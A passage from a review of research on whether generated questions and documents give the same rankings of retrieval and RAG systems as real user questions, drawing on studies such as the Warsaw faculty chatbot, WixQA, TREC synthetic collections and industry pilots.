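Kucia and Gawlik (2026) also compared search methods in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* and found that generated questions can favor the wrong retriever. They studied a chatbot that answers questions about timetables, scholarships and procedures for a faculty at Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook, with its default settings, generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDFs. In a survey, 89 students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered.

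The students' questions averaged 6.8 words and the generated ones 15.7. A student might write just "Session end date?" Class schedules were the topic of 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones, while internships and theses came up four to five times as often in the generated set.

The real questions drew on 53 sources and the generated questions on 165. Part of that gap is because the generated set was larger, as only 165 real questions had an identifiable source page. The real questions were also more concentrated, which is the more meaningful difference. The academic calendar alone was the source for 25.3% of the 165 real questions, while the most-used source in the generated set accounted for 5.5%.

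Hit@5 here is the share of questions whose source page appears in the top five results. ChromaDB and Qdrant are two vector databases.

| Retriever | Hit@5, generated | Hit@5, real | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChromaDB, dense | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Qdrant, dense | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Qdrant, dense and BM25 merged | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |

A team that used only the generated questions would choose the merged search, which led by almost five points. That lead disappeared on the real questions, probably because a question of a few words gives BM25 little to match. The scores of 0.545 and 0.527 differ by only three questions out of 165, which is weak support for the inverted ranking that Kucia and Gawlik describe. It is safer to conclude only that the real questions gave no reason to choose the slowest option. This may not hold at a company whose employees type ticket numbers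 or error codes, which are short but easy for BM25 to match.

Sample size does not explain the drop. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions, and the merged search scored at least 0.824 on every sample.

Even the lower scores may overstate how well the retrievers work. A program that returned the same five most-requested pages for every question would score 0.545 on the real set, as high as the best retriever, but only 0.233 on the generated set. Nobody could pick those five pages without seeing the questions first, but the comparison shows how much a few popular pages can contribute to a score.

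The retrieval scores also leave out 157 of the 322 real questions (49%) because no single page could answer them. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. Every generated question had a source page by design, so the generated set can't test whether the chatbot declines a question or passes it to a person.

The survey is an imperfect substitute for live use because students filling in a form may write less than they would in a chat. The two people who labeled the questions had also helped build the corpus, and usually only one of them judged each question.

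### WixQA: three sets of questions about one help center

Cohen, Burg and colleagues (2025), in *WixQA*, provide a similar comparison with a company's customers. They released 6,221 help articles from the website builder Wix, with three sets of questions:

- 200 real customer questions, with answers written by support experts
- 200 questions that a language model condensed from customers' chats with a support bot, with answers that experts checked by following the steps
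- 6,221 questions that GPT-4o wrote, one from each article

They ran the same eight systems on each set, combining BM25 or the dense model E5 with one of four language models. GPT-4o graded the answers for factuality, meaning how much of the essential information in the reference answer they contained:

| System | Real | Condensed from chats | Generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
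| BM25, GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| E5, Claude 3.7 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| BM25, Claude 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| E5, GPT-4o mini | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| E5, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| BM25, GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| BM25, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Excluding ties, 23 pairs of systems ranked in the same order on the real and condensed questions, and two ranked in opposite orders. On the real and generated questions, 15 pairs ranked in the same order and nine in opposite orders. With the usual correction for ties, Kendall's tau is 0.79 between the real and condensed questions and 0.24 between the real and generated ones.

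The scores on the generated questions all lie between 0.83 and 0.87, so some of those nine disagreements could be noise. This narrow range is a weakness of the generated set, because scores so close together can't show which system is better. GPT-4o's first place also calls for some caution, because GPT-4o wrote the generated questions and graded all the answers.

The ranking of retrievers was more stable. E5 found more of the needed information than BM25 on all three sets, but its lead was eight or nine points on the real questions and at most two on the generated ones. This fits van Elburg and colleagues' finding that generated questions are a better guide to retrieval than to the choice of language model.

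A plausible reason for the difference is that 27% of the real questions and 14% of the condensed ones need more than one article, while none of the generated ones do. Question length probably isn't the main reason, since the condensed questions are the shortest of the three, with a median of 12 tokens, compared with 19 for the real ones and 24 for the generated ones. Condensing real chats seems to preserve what people needed to know, so it is a promising method for a company with old support logs.

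In *EKRAG*, a paper from NVIDIA, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) took about 200 questions that financial analysts had asked a company chatbot and sorted them by type. Fourteen people then wrote about 1,350 questions of the same types about public company documents. The mix of questions therefore has some basis in real use, but the experiments use only the writers' questions, so they can't show whether the systems would rank the same way on the analysts' own questions.

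As in Warsaw, merging keyword and dense search gave no real gain on EKRAG. However, this only weakly supports the Warsaw result, because BM25 alone found only 7.4% of the relevant chunks in its top ten, while the best single dense model found 83.9%. BM25's score is so low that it may well come from a fault in the setup.

### Missing labels and generated documents

Search researchers have tested generated questions with many more systems. In 2023, TREC's Deep Learning track included 51 real queries from Bing and 31 that language models had written. Rahmani, Craswell and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Test Collections for Retrieval Evaluation*, compared the rankings of 31 retrieval systems on the two sets. The result depended heavily on how they labeled the passages for the generated queries:

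| Labels for the generated queries | Tau with the real queries |
|---|---|
| People judged the passages | 0.82 |
| GPT-4 judged the passages | 0.86 |
| Only the passage behind each query counted as relevant | 0.16 |

When only the source document counts as a right result, the two sets put roughly 42% of system pairs in opposite orders. Company tests risk the same problem because this is the easiest way to label a generated question, and both WixQA's generated set and the Warsaw study use it. The problem should be smaller in a help center than in TREC's corpus of 138 million passages, where many other passages may answer the same query. EnterpriseRAG-Bench tries to avoid it by pooling and relabeling results.

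The high agreement in the other two rows also depended on experts, who kept only 31 of 97 generated queries. Craswell, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track*, also report close agreement (0.85) but say that selecting usable queries took human effort. A company that skips this selection may not see the same agreement.

A follow-up, *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* by Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025), found that GPT-4's labels raised scores for all kinds of systems and gave GPT-based systems a small extra advantage in average precision. The effect on rankings was smaller. *STCALIR* (2026) puts the follow-up's tau values between 0.72 and 0.91.

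Company benchmarks usually have generated documents as well. In *GenTREC*, Türkmen, Kutlu and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the ranking of retrieval systems. They kept TREC's human-written search topics, replaced its news articles with 96,196 documents written by ChatGPT, and ranked ten systems on both collections. Agreement between the two rankings, measured by tau, was 0.95 for precision in the top 100 results, 0.78 for mean average precision and 0.23 for precision in the top ten. Researchers conventionally treat 0.9 or more as high agreement.

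The top ten results matter most for RAG because many systems pass only about that many to the model. Every system tested had a precision above 0.8 in the top ten on the generated documents, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 on the real ones, so the scores on the generated documents were too close together to separate the systems.

The artificial writing may not be the cause, though. When the team randomly cut the real collection to the same number of documents, the resulting rankings agreed no better with those from the full collection, with an average tau of 0.23 for the top ten and 0.78 for mean average precision. Rankings can also differ between real tests, as with two TREC sets of 50 human-written topics each, which had a tau of only 0.38 on mean average precision over the same documents. A low tau between generated and real questions is therefore strong evidence against the generated ones only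 if two sets of real questions would have agreed better.

### Evidence from systems in use

There is very little evidence about whether benchmark scores predict how well a company's RAG system works in daily use. No published study appears to have compared rankings on HERB, WinSyn or EnterpriseRAG-Bench with results from a live system. Many companies don't use automatic scores at all. In the interview study *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Industry* (2025), participants from eight projects said that experts checked answers by hand. Two of the eight also collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and another participant had built a test set from anonymized past queries.

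*EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long pilot at Bloomberg in which 55 employees asked an assistant roughly 4,000 questions. The team turned about 500 of these into a private test set. With Llama 3.3 70B, 93% of the new system's answers cited at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient, compared with 73% for ordinary prompting. The pilot also revealed faults that the team could then measure, such as links to pages that didn't exist. This is good evidence about two ways of producing citations at one company, but it doesn't show whether a public benchmark would have favored the same one.

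*Scaling Retrieval Augmented Generation with RAG Fusion* (Medrano, Verma and Chhabra, 2026) tested a support system at Dell on 115 questions generated from known articles. When the system searched with a paraphrase as well as the original question, the share of questions with the right article in the top ten fell from about 51% to between 44% and 48%. The paper describes real queries as often short and underspecified. Paraphrasing should help most when the original wording is poor, so a test on generated questions may understate its benefit.

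Two studies of other AI products show what proper validation involves. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (Li, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an automatic score for a chat assistant at Meta predicted the results of A/B tests, in which randomly chosen users get different versions. In 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, the raw score pointed in the wrong direction 31 times, while a composite score calibrated on earlier experiments never did. The A/B tests measured how much people used the assistant, not whether its answers were right.

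The other study, *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), compared five offline benchmarks with A/B tests of 20 candidate models. None of the relationships it shows was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With only 20 candidates, split between two phases, the study could have missed a real relationship. But the result is a reason not to assume that a sensible-looking benchmark predicts what users will do.

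### The case for generated data

The strongest reason to generate company records is privacy, since few companies can publish their e-mails, customer files and invoices. WixQA and EKRAG both use public documents, so neither can test questions like the one about the $200 credit. Without generated records, hardly any public benchmark could test such questions.

Generated data can also come with known answers, as in WinSyn and OrgForge. Labels for real records are often incomplete. At Bloomberg, for example, experts listed enough sources to support an answer but not every relevant one, so Kabra and colleagues didn't count citations of unlisted sources as errors.

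Designers can also change the size of a corpus or the date of a question while keeping everything else the same, which is rarely possible with live traffic. They can cover rare subjects as well. Students seldom ask about thesis rules, but a wrong answer could delay one of them by a semester, and a test made only of popular questions might miss the error.

The main objection to generated questions is that a question written from a document tends to contain the right terms and always has an answer. Employees often don't know which terms the right document uses, or whether it exists. More realistic documents don't solve this problem. EnterpriseRAG-Bench's files cluster about as closely as Onyx's own, but that doesn't make its questions more like those employees ask. Known answers are also only as reliable as the process that produced them, since a model can repeat an invented detail from one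 document to the next, as Flynt's experiment with OrgForge suggested.

Better generators can reduce the mismatch. *Generating Diverse Q&A Benchmarks for RAG Evaluation with DataMorgana* (2025) presents a tool that lets a company describe its expected users and types of question, then generates questions to fit. The company still has to know what its users will ask. The default generator in Warsaw produced no questions in the academic calendar category, which made up 7.5% of students' questions. A designer who hadn't spoken to students could easily have left out that category too.

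A generated test can show that a system fails when a policy changes or when the evidence is in two applications, because the designer knows exactly what changed. How often employees will run into that failure depends on what they ask, so estimating it requires questions from real users.

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real questions before launch and comparing their topics, length and sources with those of the generated set. A sample this small would reveal a drop as large as the one in Warsaw, but it wouldn't distinguish between two good systems, because a score of 55% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.
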